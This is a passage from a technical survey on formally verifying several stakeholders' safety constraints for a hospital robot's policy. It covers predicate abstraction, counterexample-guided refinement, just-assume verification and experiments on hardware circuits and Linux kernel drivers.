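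The parties could instead set a separate limit for each constraint. In *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) distinguish these limits from a limit on the joint probability and point out that separate limits may allow more flexible modelling. A verifier can check the limits one at a time for a fixed policy, but choosing a policy still requires considering them together.

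Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example with two goals and three possible actions.

| Action | Probability of reaching goal 1 | Probability of reaching goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a₁* | 0.6 | 0 |
| *a₂* | 0 | 0.8 |
| *a₃* | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Goal 1 is achievable with probability 0.6 and goal 2 with probability 0.8 when each is analysed separately, but no single strategy achieves both figures. A strategy may choose between actions at random, so intermediate results are also possible. If the first party requires a probability of 0.55, the best strategy picks *a₁* and *a₃* equally often, and the second party gets 0.25. The best available combinations form the Pareto curve, on which neither party can gain unless the other loses. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes the same difficulty with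 time and energy use, where standard techniques compute a separate strategy for each but the user needs one strategy for both.

With known methods, adding parties can increase computation time much more than enlarging the world model. Etessami and colleagues give a method that takes time polynomial in the size of the model to decide whether a given combination is achievable. Listing the whole Pareto curve can take longer, because the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial even with two goals, but they can approximate the curve efficiently. Randour and colleagues show that the general problem of reaching several targets with given probabilities is PSPACE-hard. The known algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the query, so it suits a large model with a few constraints better than one with many parties. They solve the problem in polynomial time when the targets are nested,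 meaning that each set of states contains the next.

### Proofs that need another party's constraint

Even with a fixed policy and strict "never reach" constraints, a party's own predicates may not be enough for a proof. Sometimes another party's constraint supplies the missing fact.

Suppose a data officer joins the hospital's three parties and demands that the robot's memory never contain an image from a ward. Whenever the camera is on, the robot saves an image in the next step. The data officer's model has a single predicate, *stored*, true if the memory contains a ward image. The group "not *stored*" includes a state where the memory is empty and the camera is on in a ward. One step later the memory contains a ward image, so the verifier reports a violation. The privacy officer's constraint rules out the earlier state, but the data officer's model doesn't use that constraint.

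The usual way to prove a "never reach" constraint is to find an inductive invariant. This is a condition on states with three properties:

- Every start state satisfies it.
- If a state satisfies it, so does every state that can come next.
- No forbidden state satisfies it.

By induction on the number of steps, every reachable state satisfies the condition, so no reachable state is forbidden. A constraint can hold on every run without being inductive itself. The data officer's constraint is an example, because one step can lead from an empty memory to one that holds a ward image.

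Suppose the policy switches the camera off in the same step that the robot enters a ward, and keeps it off inside. Then the combined condition "no ward image in memory, and no camera running in a ward" is inductive. A stronger statement can be easier to prove than a weaker one because it excludes more of the states from which a violation could follow. Goldberg and colleagues discuss this apparent paradox.

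Running two analyses side by side does not supply the missing fact, because, as *A Survey on Product Operators in Abstract Interpretation* (Cortesi, Costantini and Ferrara, 2013) explains, it finds nothing that separate runs would miss. A reduced product finds more because it uses the results of each analysis to sharpen the other. If one analysis shows that a number is between 2 and 4, and another shows that it is odd, the number must be 3. For the robot, if one analysis shows that *stopped* is true, then *fast* must be false. However, programmers have to write separate rules for exchanging facts for each combination of analyses. A complete exchange can also take a lot of computation, so tools often do only a partial one.

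### Just-assume verification

The method of Goldberg and colleagues uses the other parties' constraints themselves as the facts to exchange. They call it just-assume verification, because nobody has to prove the assumptions first. To check party *i*'s constraint, the verifier looks for a run in which

1. every state before the last satisfies all the parties' constraints, and
2. the last state breaks party *i*'s constraint.

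If no such run exists, the constraint holds locally. A constraint that holds without any assumptions holds globally.

In predicate abstraction, the assumptions need not add any abstract states. The verifier can include them in the solver's formula, so that a transition exists only if it starts from a concrete state that satisfies every constraint. The data officer's model then keeps its two abstract states, whereas a joint model with *stored*, *camera* and *ward* could have eight. A ward image can enter the memory only while the camera is running in a ward, and the assumption excludes all such states, so the transition from "not *stored*" to "*stored*" disappears.

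Two constraints can rely on each other without making the argument circular, because each check assumes the constraints only for earlier states. Suppose every constraint holds locally, yet some run breaks one. Take the first state on that run that breaks any constraint, and let *i* be a party whose constraint it breaks. All earlier states satisfy all the constraints, so the check for party *i* would have detected this violation, which contradicts the assumption that *i*'s constraint holds locally. Therefore, if all the constraints hold locally, they all hold globally.

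If some constraints fail their local checks, the constraints that pass are no longer certain to hold. Suppose the privacy officer's constraint fails and the data officer's holds locally. The local checks then show only that a ward image cannot enter the memory unless some party's constraint has failed earlier, so the data officer has no guarantee until developers fix the camera. Goldberg and colleagues call the constraints that fail locally the debugging set, because they break first and developers should deal with them first.

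Engineers also write some requirements that they expect to fail. For instance, to confirm that the robot can reach the pharmacy, they may have the verifier try to prove that the robot never gets there, expecting a counterexample. Other checks must not assume such a requirement, because that would exclude every run that continues past the pharmacy.

### Experiments on hardware designs

Goldberg and colleagues tested the method on circuits from the 2012 and 2013 Hardware Model Checking Competitions. The experiments involved no neural policies or stakeholders, and the joint method checked the conjunction of all requirements on the full circuit instead of building a joint predicate abstraction. Both methods used IC3, an algorithm that builds an inductive invariant by adding one small condition at a time. IC3 is still in use, and *SecIC3* (2026) builds on rIC3, which won both the bit-level and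 word-level tracks of the competition in 2025.

The gains were largest on designs with faulty requirements. The table compares three methods on five of the eight such designs. For just-assume, "decided" means decided locally.

| Design | Requirements | Joint | Separate, no assumptions | Just-assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6s207 | 33 | 23 undecided after 10 h | 23 undecided after 7 h | all decided in 22 s |
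| 6s254 | 14 | all decided in 225 s | all decided in 237 s | all decided in 2 s |
| 6s258 | 80 | 50 undecided after 10 h | 70 undecided after 10 h | 7 undecided after 2.4 h |
| 6s335 | 61 | all decided in 260 s | 3 undecided after 54 min | all decided in 56 s |
| 6s380 | 897 | 502 undecided after 10 h | 698 undecided after 10 h | all decided in 550 s |

The assumptions account for most of this improvement, since separate checks without them did no better than joint ones. But the methods establish slightly different things. On 6s380, just-assume found three requirements that fail first and showed that the other 894 hold locally, while the joint method found 395 that fail globally.

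In one example circuit, a bug lets a counter pass its limit, but only after a long count, and another requirement fails before that. IC3 took 1,278 seconds to find the long counterexample for an 18-bit counter and failed to find it within an hour for a 20-bit one. When the other requirement was assumed to hold, proving that the counter stays within its limit took no more than 0.02 seconds at any size, because the counter then resets correctly.

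On eight designs where every requirement holds, neither method was clearly better, and each was faster on four. The joint method proved everything, while just-assume left three requirements undecided on two designs until the team changed the order of the checks. Assumptions made little difference on most of these designs. So just-assume may save little time if a policy already meets all its constraints.

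Joint checks had more trouble when there were very many requirements. On the first 100 of 13,784 requirements for one circuit, the joint method decided none in 10 hours, while just-assume decided 97 in 53 minutes. Goldberg and colleagues explain that each requirement may depend on only a few variables while their conjunction depends on many. A few hard requirements can also delay the rest. On another circuit, however, the joint method proved 500 requirements in 12 minutes, while just-assume took 54 minutes and left one undecided.

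### What each separate check pays for again

Every separate check has to cover the policy and the shared dynamics again. If the policy is a neural network, each party's solver queries include that network. The safety officer's and fire officer's proofs both need the equations for how the robot speeds up and brakes.

Suppose handling the policy and shared dynamics costs *c* each time. Let *pᵢ* be the remaining cost of party *i*'s proof and *J* the remaining cost of a joint proof. Separate checks cost *mc* + *p₁* + … + *pₘ* in total, and a joint check costs *c* + *J*. Separate checks are cheaper exactly when

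(*m* − 1)*c* < *J* − (*p₁* + … + *pₘ*).

*J* can grow exponentially with the number of parties and soon outweigh the work repeated across the separate models when the parties describe unrelated things, but it may not when they describe the same thing. In the earlier example where ten parties each set three speed limits, the joint model has 31 abstract states and the ten separate models have 40 in total.

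Verifiers can avoid some of the repetition by saving and reusing what they prove. The conditions that IC3 adds for one requirement are true of every reachable state, so they remain valid when it checks another requirement of the same system. On a circuit with 630 requirements, just-assume without this reuse left 505 undecided after 10 hours; with reuse, it proved all of them in 1.9 hours. Reuse can also slow verification down. On a circuit with only five requirements, the time rose from 15 minutes to 2.9 hours, with one requirement still undecided.

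A compromise is to check similar requirements together and dissimilar ones separately. *MPBMC*, by Guha Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), uses a neural network to group circuit requirements that depend on similar logic, and a requirement may belong to several groups. They tested the groups on ten circuits by searching for violations up to a growing number of steps. Among requirements that benefited from grouping, the search went 14 to 430 per cent deeper on average, depending on the circuit. When they grouped requirements at random on one circuit, the solver accumulated more intermediate facts than it did for any single requirement, which can make a shared run slower than separate ones.

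## Adding detail only where a proof needs it

Separate models keep the parties' vocabularies apart, but a constraint may still need predicates that its own party never mentioned, as the safety officer's false alarm showed. The refinement loop finds the missing predicates automatically and adds them only after a proof fails without them.

### The refinement loop

The loop in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* has four steps:

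1. Build a simplified model from a small set of predicates.
2. Search it for a bad run. If there is none, the constraint holds in the full model, and the loop ends.
3. If there is one, replay it in the full model. If the full model can follow it, report a real violation and stop.
4. Otherwise, split at least one abstract state so that this bad run disappears, and return to step 2.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, describe the replay. It begins with all the concrete start states in the run's first abstract state. At each step, the verifier computes every concrete state that can come next and keeps those that belong to the run's next abstract state. If any states remain at the end, the violation is real. If none remain at any step, the alarm is false, and the concrete system can follow the run only as far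 as the last abstract state that still had some.

In an example from Clarke and colleagues, a single variable takes the values 1 to 12, grouped in threes, and a bad run passes through the four groups in order. The replay reaches only 9 in the third group, and no step leads from 9 to the fourth group. The abstract model has a transition between these two groups because a step leads from 7 to the fourth group. They call 9 a dead-end state, 7 a bad state and 8, which is neither, an irrelevant state. To remove the false alarm, the loop has to put 7 and 9 in different groups, and 8 can go with either.

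If the full model has finitely many states, the loop always ends with the right answer, because each round splits a group and a group with one state cannot be split further. In the worst case, though, the splitting continues until every concrete state is in its own group, which recreates the full model that the abstraction was meant to avoid.

### Proving the camera constraint

Suppose the robot can enter a ward only from that ward's entrance, a strip of corridor too wide to cross in one step. The policy switches the camera off in any step that takes the robot from the rest of the corridor into an entrance. It sends the camera no commands while the robot is at an entrance or inside a ward, so the camera stays as it is. Elsewhere, the policy may switch the camera on or off. The robot starts at a charging station far from any ward, with its camera on.

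The first simplified model uses the privacy officer's two predicates, *camera* and *ward*, and has four abstract states. The search finds a one-step bad run, from "camera on, outside a ward" to "camera on, inside a ward". The model allows this step because the first abstract state includes a robot at an entrance with its camera on, and the policy would let that robot go straight in. The replay starts at the charging station, from which no single step leads into a ward, so the alarm is false.

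The verifier now works backwards from the violation. The weakest precondition of a condition is the least demanding requirement on the state before a step that guarantees the condition after it. *Lazy Abstraction* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2002) computes it for a simple assignment by substitution. For example, a step might add 0.2 m/s to a speed that must be at most 1 m/s afterwards. Replacing the speed with the speed plus 0.2 in that condition gives speed + 0.2 ≤ 1, so the speed must be at most 0.8 m/s before the step.

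The same reasoning applies to the camera. The robot was outside a ward before the step and is inside with its camera on afterwards. The step didn't change the camera, so the robot must have been at an entrance with its camera on. The model already tracks *camera*, so the loop adds only *entrance* as a new predicate.

| Abstract state | Possible next abstract states | Reached from the start? |
|---|---|---|
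| Elsewhere, camera on | elsewhere with camera on or off; entrance with camera off | yes |
| Elsewhere, camera off | elsewhere with camera on or off; entrance with camera off | yes |
| Entrance, camera off | entrance, ward or elsewhere, all with camera off | yes |
| Ward, camera off | ward or entrance, both with camera off | yes |
| Entrance, camera on | entrance, ward or elsewhere, all with camera on | no |
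| Ward, camera on (forbidden) | ward or entrance, both with camera on | no |

The third predicate gives six possible abstract states instead of eight because the robot cannot be in a ward and at an entrance at once. The search reaches four of them, and none of the four leads to the other two, so the proof is complete after one refinement.

In the joint model, *entrance* adds a fourth place to the existing three (in a ward, at the fire door and elsewhere), assuming no ward entrance is at the fire door. The number of abstract states rises from 36 to 48 (3 × 4 × 2 × 2). With separate models, the total rises only from 12 to 14.

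Recent tools still use this kind of step. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) applies it to systems whose states are graphs. Its running example starts with two predicates, one for the start states and one for the forbidden states. Adding a predicate derived from a weakest precondition then removes the false alarm. When the policy is a neural network, working backwards through a transition also requires reasoning about the network. A later section covers experiments on this.

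### Why the smallest model is hard to find

The predicate "the robot is at the charging station" would also remove the first false alarm, because, like *entrance*, it separates the dead-end state from the bad one. But the next search would then find a bad run from the charging station to the rest of the corridor and on into a ward. To remove that run in the same way, the loop would add a predicate for the places one step from the charging station, then another for those two steps away, and so on. If the nearest entrance were 20 steps away, this would take about 20 rounds instead of one.

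Ideally, the loop would choose the split that creates the fewest new groups. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding this split is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. In one of their examples, a group contains nine states, one for each combination of two variables that can each take three values. The refinement divides the values of each variable separately. One way of dividing them separates the dead-end states from the bad ones with six smaller groups, and another needs only four.

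The irrelevant states make the problem hard. Two values of a variable can stay together if combining them doesn't group a dead-end state with a bad one. But a value may be compatible with each of two others that can't be combined with each other, so each choice affects the rest. Clarke and colleagues show that the problem is at least as hard as dividing a network into the fewest clusters in which every member is directly connected to every other. They add that no fast algorithm can even approximate the answer unless P = NP.

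Without irrelevant states, there is a unique best split, and an algorithm can find it quickly. The tool therefore treats every irrelevant state as bad, even though this creates some unnecessary groups. It found a subtle error in the design of a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 one-bit memory elements, using only three refinements. Two other verifiers could not handle the design.

Tian and Duan (2010), in *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking*, avoid searching for a best split by adding an artificial variable with one value on the dead-end states, another on the bad states and no defined value elsewhere. This divides the abstract state where the run breaks down into two or three and leaves the others unchanged. For the camera constraint, only "camera on, outside a ward" would be split, so the model would have five or six abstract states. Tian and Duan also point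 out that making the fewest hidden variables visible, which is itself NP-hard, doesn't always give the smallest model.

These methods handle one false alarm at a time, looking for a small refinement for each. Together, these small refinements can still make the model larger than necessary, as in the charging station example.

### Taking predicates from proofs

When a replay fails, a solver has in effect proved that the bad run is impossible. That proof usually relies on only a few facts about the run, which are good candidates for new predicates. Craig interpolation extracts these facts. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) describes how verifiers use the technique.

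The technique cuts the bad run at some point. Let *A* be everything the run requires before the cut and *B* everything it requires afterwards. An interpolant is a condition that

- follows from *A*,
- contradicts *B*, and
- mentions only variables that appear in both.

For the camera's first bad run, *A* is the claim that the robot is at the charging station with its camera on and a full battery. *B* is the claim that it moves into a ward in the next step with its camera on. "The robot is not at an entrance" is an interpolant. An interpolant cannot include the battery level, because *B* doesn't include it.

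But "the robot is at the charging station" also meets all three conditions. Interpolation excludes facts that appear on only one side of the run, but may produce a predicate that leads to many more rounds. The interpolant a tool finds depends on the proof its solver happens to produce.

In *Abstractions from proofs*, Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2004) propose that at each position in a program, the model should record only relationships between the current values of variables, and only those that the proof of correctness needs.

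Interpolation still partly limits the detail when one run checks many constraints. Each false alarm concerns a particular violation, so interpolation finds only the few predicates needed to rule it out. But a joint model combines the predicates found for different parties, and each predicate can double the model's size. A tool can also start a run with the predicates saved from the previous one, and a later section covers how well this works for software.

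### Different detail in different places

The basic loop tracks every predicate everywhere and rebuilds the whole model after each refinement. Lazy abstraction, which Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues introduced in 2002, instead builds a search tree in which each node has its own set of predicates. When a run that violates a constraint turns out to be impossible in the real system, the tool works backwards from the violation until it finds a node where the condition for reaching the violation contradicts what is known about the run. It adds the new predicates from that node onwards and keeps what it has already proved about the rest of the tree.

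One example is a short program that must never acquire a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold. On one branch, the proof depends on whether the variables *new* and *old* are equal. On the other, it depends on whether a third variable is zero, and neither branch needs the other's predicate.

The reduction varied across tests on six small programs and device drivers. A simplified 370-line Windows serial driver needed 28 predicates in total but at most 18 at any one node, which lowers the limit on combinations at a node from 2²⁸ to 2¹⁸, a factor of about 1,000. The property being checked has two cases on separate branches that need different predicates. Two other programs needed slightly fewer predicates at any one node than in total, and the remaining three needed all their predicates at the same node.

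A single run can check many constraints with little computation if they need detail in different places. In the joint model of the hospital robot, the privacy proof needs *camera* only at entrances and inside wards, because the policy always switches the camera off on arrival at an entrance. This example assumes that *stopped* matters only at the fire door, and that the safety officer's *fast* and *near* matter everywhere.

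| Place | Distinctions tracked | Abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| In a ward | *fast*, *near*, *camera* | 8 |
| At a ward entrance | *fast*, *near*, *camera* | 8 |
| At the fire door | three speed bands, *near* | 6 |
| Elsewhere | *fast*, *near* | 4 |

The total is 26 instead of 48, but the safety officer's predicates still combine with everyone else's, since people can be anywhere in the hospital. If ten parties all had rules that applied throughout the building, lazy abstraction would save little. Lazy abstraction also suits ordinary programs better than neural policies, because different predicates can matter at different places in a program. A neural policy repeats one large computation at every step, so the places have to come from the world model, as they do here.

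### Leaving out variables

Some variables cannot affect a constraint, and a verifier can remove them before it chooses any predicates. It starts with the variables in the constraint and repeatedly adds every variable that can influence the next value of one already in the set, until there are none left to add. The resulting set is the constraint's cone of influence. Removing the variables outside it creates no false alarms, because they cannot affect the variables that remain.

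A cone often includes nearly every variable. If the robot's policy sends it to the charging station when the battery is low, the battery level affects the robot's position, so it belongs to the cone of any constraint that depends on position. If a neural policy takes the battery level as an input, the battery level is in the cone of almost every constraint, even if it rarely affects what the robot does.

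Localization reduction, which Robert Kurshan described in 1994, can also remove such variables. The verifier keeps only the variables closely connected to the constraint and lets the others take any value at each step. The real values are among those allowed, so the simplified model is a sound abstraction. If this freedom causes a false alarm, the verifier restores some of the variables. For the camera constraint, the verifier could let the battery level jump from 71 per cent to 3 per cent in one step without affecting the proof.

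Clarke and colleagues point out that localization either keeps a whole variable or drops it. Predicates can keep only some of the information in a variable. The camera proof needs the robot's position only to tell wards, entrances and other places apart, but localization would keep every position the robot can occupy.

Clarke and colleagues used hardware designs to compare their refinement tool with a verifier that relied only on the cone of influence. The second and third columns count variables, and the abstraction figure is for the tool's first model.

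| Design | Variables | Removed by cone of influence | Simplified by abstraction | Speed-up from abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 40 | 30 | 34–39 | 1.2 times |
| PCI bus | 50 | 4 | 12–13 | 4 times |
| Industrial design 1 | 72 | 0 | 50 | 11 times |
| Industrial design 2 | 101 | 0 | 84 | 15 times |
| Industrial design 3 | 190 | 0 | 173 | 41 times |

Abstraction helped most on the three industrial designs, where cone-of-influence reduction removed no variables. On the guidance design, that reduction had already removed most of the variables, so abstraction could add little.

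Both methods lose some of their benefit in a joint model. The joint cone of influence is the union of the parties' cones, so one constraint that depends on every variable brings them all into the check. With localization, a variable restored for one party stays in the model for all of them. The loss is smaller when the parties' constraints depend on the same variables. For example, eight constraints on the robot's speed could share the variables that describe its movement.

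### Removing redundant predicates

Similar false alarms tend to produce similar predicates, so a long series of refinements can leave a model with more than it needs. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Making Predicate Abstraction Efficient*, give three tests for a predicate that a verifier can remove:

- Other predicates already determine its value in every state.
- The simplified model satisfies the same "never reach" constraints without it.
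- The simplified model is bisimilar to the original without it, so the two models match step for step.

To remove the predicate, the verifier merges abstract states that differ only in its value. It doesn't have to return to the full model.

The first test becomes more useful as more parties join. One party may write "the camera is on" and another "the robot is recording video". If these predicates always agree, one of them is redundant whatever the constraints are. Removing it leaves the number of possible abstract states unchanged but reduces the number of solver calls needed to build the model.

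The second test tends to become less useful. Whether a predicate is redundant depends on which constraints the model has to preserve. A verifier that checks only the speed constraint can remove *entrance*, but one that also checks the camera constraint has to keep it. A joint model can drop a predicate only when no party's proof depends on it.

For hardware, *Making Predicate Abstraction Efficient* also keeps the simplified model from becoming larger than the full one. If a cluster of related predicates outnumbers the bits of memory they describe, the tool tracks the bits instead. This does not help when quantities such as speed and distance can take infinitely many values.

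### When refinement does not end

With infinitely many concrete states, the loop can keep adding predicates forever even when a few simple ones would be enough. *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (Jhala and McMillan, 2006) shows this with a short program. It copies two numbers, *i* and *j*, into *x* and *y*, then subtracts 1 from both *x* and *y* until *x* is zero. The constraint is that if *i* and *j* are equal, *y* must be zero at the end.

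The first false alarm skips the subtraction, and weakest preconditions give predicates such as *x* = 0 and *y* = 0. The next subtracts once and gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. Each new predicate rules out just one more possible number of repetitions, so the process never ends. But the predicates *i* = *j*, *x* = 0 and *x* = *y* would prove the constraint, because if *x* and *y* start equal, subtracting 1 from both keeps them equal.

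Interpolation can fail in the same way, producing *x* = *i* − 1, then *x* = *i* − 2, and so on. Jhala and McMillan prevent this by restricting the numbers that interpolants may contain. At first they allow only 0, and they raise the limit only when the tool cannot rule out a false alarm without larger numbers. Because the tool cannot use 1, it has to find a more general reason why the run is impossible, and it arrives at *x* = *y*. They prove that this method always succeeds if some finite set of predicates is enough for a proof. But Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues show in *Lazy Abstraction* that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a set exists.

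Lazy abstraction can also loop forever if it keeps an old part of the search tree after a refinement. In another of Henzinger and colleagues' examples, the tool continues from that part and builds the same subtree again each time. Deleting the old part and searching it again with the new predicate prevents this.

Another approach, called widening, makes the search converge by deliberately overestimating the set of reachable states. The overestimate can also cause false alarms. In *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement*, Yavuz (2017) presents a tool that determines what caused each one. If the predicates were too coarse, the tool adds new ones by interpolation, and if the widening went too far, it applies widening later in the search.

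The safety officer's speed constraint has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the policy acts every tenth of a second and brakes steadily, slowing the robot by 0.1 m/s each time. For the robot to be *fast* and *near* after one step of braking, its speed before that step must have been above 1.1 m/s. For the same to hold after two steps, its starting speed must have been above 1.2 m/s. Each round of working backwards adds another speed threshold and a matching condition on the gap to the nearest person. The process stops after four rounds, since a fifth would require a speed above the robot's maximum of 1.5 m/s. If the policy acted every hundredth of a second, the process would take 49 rounds.

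One predicate, *clear*, can replace all of these. It holds when the gap in metres is at least 3*v* − 1, where *v* is the speed in metres per second.

- When braking begins, the gap is at least 3.7 m, because it was above 4 m one step earlier and shrinks by at most 0.3 m per step. At the top speed of 1.5 m/s, *clear* requires only 3.5 m, so it is true.
- With each step of braking, the gap shrinks by at most 0.3 m, and the gap that *clear* requires also falls by 0.3 m. So *clear* remains true.
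- If the speed is above 1 m/s, *clear* requires a gap of more than 2 m. A robot that is *fast* and *clear* is therefore never *near*.

If the robot starts from rest, this proves the constraint, and the safety officer's model grows only from four abstract states to six. With both *entrance* and *clear*, the joint model has 64 abstract states and the three separate models have 16 in total.

### Predicates proposed by language models

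Neither of the safety officer's predicates suggests *clear*, but a person can find it by thinking about how the robot brakes. Researchers now use large language models to make similar guesses. Most of this work concerns loop invariants, conditions that stay true each time a program repeats a block of code. *LimICE* (2026) combines a language model with ICE, an existing framework that learns invariants from examples. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) responds to failed attempts by pointing out specific mistakes in the model's reasoning. *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (2026) addresses loops whose behaviour changes from one phase to the next.

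A wrong proposal doesn't lead to a wrong proof, because a solver checks that it has the three properties of an inductive invariant.

Rümmer illustrates these checks with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers and must never return a negative result. It keeps the current number in *a* and the next in *b*. The obvious proposal, "*a* is at least 0", is true on every run but isn't inductive, because if *a* were 0 and *b* were −1, one repetition would make *a* negative. The proposal "*a* and *b* are both at least 0" passes all three checks. The solver would return the same result whether the proposal came from a person, an interpolant or a language model.

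Predicate abstraction is sound for any set of predicates, whether or not they are true, so a useless predicate only splits abstract states that could have stayed together. This slows down checking and can double the size of the model. In a joint model, a useless predicate proposed for one party slows down every party's check, whereas in separate models it slows down only that party's.

The feedback after a failed proposal matters too. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) studies this in a related problem, where a language model has to find a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. An exact checker compares each proposal with the target and returns strings that the proposal wrongly includes or leaves out. A single string gives little information about the mistake, so the paper introduces clustered counterexamples, which describe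 many similar strings at once. For the robot, the equivalent would be to report a range of speeds and gaps that cause the same false alarm, instead of a single state.

The solver catches errors only in what it checks. If a language model also translates a party's rule into logic, and writes "the camera is off at the entrance" where the privacy officer meant "inside the ward", the solver may correctly prove a constraint that the officer didn't intend.

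## Experiments on software checked against many rules

Experiments are needed to find out how often a joint model grows unmanageably large, because the theory only establishes when it can. The closest controlled tests use modules of the Linux kernel, such as device drivers. Every module must follow rules for using the kernel, such as never acquiring the same lock twice. Such a rule is a "never reach" requirement, so it can stand in for one party's constraint. The module's code, together with a model of how the rest of the kernel calls it, takes the place of the policy and world model.

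*On-the-Fly Decomposition of Specifications in Software Model Checking* (Apel, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) compared checking all the rules in one run with checking each rule separately. Both methods used the verifier CPAchecker, which combines predicate abstraction with the refinement loop and lazy abstraction. A joint run therefore doesn't track every predicate everywhere, and its model can be much smaller than the full product of the separate runs' models. The times below are processor time and, unless noted, exclude preparation such as reading in the code.

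### Five rules on one driver

Apel and colleagues checked every combination of five rules on one module, a driver for Siemens Gigaset devices. Checking the five rules separately took 174 seconds in total, most of it spent on one rule.

| Rule | Requirement | Time alone (seconds) | Refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Release every USB device that the driver has obtained | 110 | 75 |
| Registration | Report an error if registering the device fails | 15 | 2 |
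| Allocation | Use a special flag when requesting memory while holding a spinlock | 18 | 5 |
| Request | Free every USB request block | 25 | 5 |
| Buffer | Free every buffer shared with the hardware | 5.9 | 0 |

Some combinations took about as long together as they did separately. Others took far longer.

| Rules checked together | Sum of separate times (seconds) | Joint time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
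| Allocation, request | 43 | 48 |
| Device, allocation | 128 | 180 |
| Device, request | 135 | 230 |
| Device, allocation, request | 153 | 3,200 |
| Device, allocation, request, buffer | 159 | 3,400 |
| Device, allocation, request, registration | 168 | no result after 1.5 hours |
| Registration, allocation, request, buffer | 64 | 63 |
| All five | 174 | no result after 1.5 hours |

Checking the trio took 3,200 seconds, while no pair took more than 230, so the pair times were a poor guide to the trio's. Extra false alarms explain little of the increase. The trio needed 113 refinements, compared with 85 in the three separate runs, but the average time per refinement rose from under 2 seconds to 28, as one would expect if the rules' distinctions were multiplying. When the registration rule was added, which takes 15 seconds alone, the run exceeded its time limit.

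The best grouping that Apel and colleagues report checks the registration, request and buffer rules together and the other two separately. Before preparation is counted, it takes 153 seconds, slightly less than the 174 for five separate runs, because the device rule takes 110 seconds however the others are grouped. Each run also needs 30 to 36 seconds of preparation, which widens the difference to 250 seconds for the three groups against 339 for the five separate runs. This preparation time is the repeated *c* in the earlier comparison of joint and separate checks.

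### Why joint runs can blow up

In the master's thesis *Assessing the Scope of Safety Properties*, Dahlberg (2017) explains how two rules can multiply a verifier's work. When two paths through a program meet again, the verifier can often merge them and explore the rest of the program once. It can't merge them if they still differ in something a rule depends on.

Suppose a program may or may not open a file, and later may or may not reserve some memory. One rule requires it to close every file it opened, and another requires it to free all the memory it reserved. After the first choice the verifier has to follow two cases, and after the second, four. If *n* rules each add such a choice, there can be 2ⁿ cases. But if the program always closes the file before it reserves any memory, the first two cases merge before the next choice, so the verifier never follows more than two at once.

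Dahlberg then checked 324 pairs of rules on 186 kernel modules. The joint model was noticeably larger than the larger of the two separate models in only 19 pairs. Dahlberg found no correlation between how much the two proofs depended on the same parts of the code and the speed of the joint run. Only 86 pairs had even one function that mattered to both proofs.

These results probably understate the risk for larger groups of rules. Dahlberg used only rules that the verifier had already proved for each module, which excluded rules too hard to prove alone. Testing pairs also can't reveal what happens when a third rule is added, and on the Gigaset driver the third rule caused the problem.

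### Fourteen rules on 250 modules

Apel and colleagues repeated the comparison on 250 modules with 14 rules, which makes 3,500 combinations of module and rule. A separate check could take up to 15 minutes, and a joint run up to 3.5 hours, the same allowance per rule. Their 2016 results seem to contradict each other:

- Joint checking was faster for 80 per cent of the modules.
- The average speedup was 5.2.
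- Total time rose from 53 hours to 97.
- Joint checking failed to decide 196 cases that separate checks had decided, or 5.6 per cent of the 3,500. It decided only five that they had not.

The average speedup gives every module equal weight, whether its check takes seconds or hours. Suppose joint checking cuts the time for each of nine modules from 60 seconds to 10 and raises the time for a tenth module from one hour to three. The speedup is 6 for each of the nine and one third for the tenth, so the average is 5.4, but the total time rises from 69 minutes to about 182.

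The real modules divide in much the same way. Apel and colleagues call a module hard if checking its rules separately was faster or decided more of them.

| Modules | Separate checks (hours) | Joint check (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 199 other modules | 17 | 3 |
| 51 hard modules | 36 | 94 |
| All 250 | 53 | 97 |

On the 199 easier modules, one pass through the code was enough for all the rules, and the verifier could prove several of them without any refinement. On the hard modules, the joint runs often ran out of time. Fourteen of them reached the limit with no result for any rule, and those runs alone took about 49 hours.

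Timeouts also explain the lost results. A separate check that times out leaves only one rule undecided, but a joint run that times out leaves every remaining rule undecided. Separate checks decided at least some rules for 11 of those 14 modules. A developer who wants to find errors quickly in many programs might accept these losses. But the average speedup is a poor guide for a single policy that has to satisfy every party, because that policy may be one of the hard cases.

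### Splitting the rules during a run

A verifier can switch between the two methods partway through. In Apel and colleagues' approach, it starts by checking all the rules together and splits them up when the joint run becomes too difficult.

To make this possible, they keep the rules separate from the program's code. Each rule is a small automaton, a machine with a few states such as "lock held" and "lock free", which follows the program's steps. The verifier adds a rule's bookkeeping to the program as it explores, and only for rules that are switched on, so it can drop a rule partway through and continue with the others. If it ran all the automata side by side, their states could multiply like the parties' predicates.

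In a sample run from SoSy-Lab's replication package, *On-The-Fly Decomposition of Specifications in Software Model Checking*, the verifier starts by checking a Gigaset driver against the registration, allocation and request rules. It finds a violation of the request rule, continues without that rule and proves the other two. By then it has reached 119,112 abstract states.

Apel and colleagues tested four ways of splitting the rules on the same 250 modules in 2016.

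| Method | Time (hours) | Results lost |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule separately | 53 | none |
| All together, no splitting | 97 | 196 (5.6%) |
| A: all together for up to 15 minutes, then undecided rules one at a time | 53 | 17 (0.49%) |
| B: as A, but set aside rules that cause many refinements | 56 | 13 (0.37%) |
| C: all together, then seemingly irrelevant rules together, then the rest one at a time | 33 | 17 (0.49%) |
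| D: B and C combined | 33 | 16 (0.46%) |

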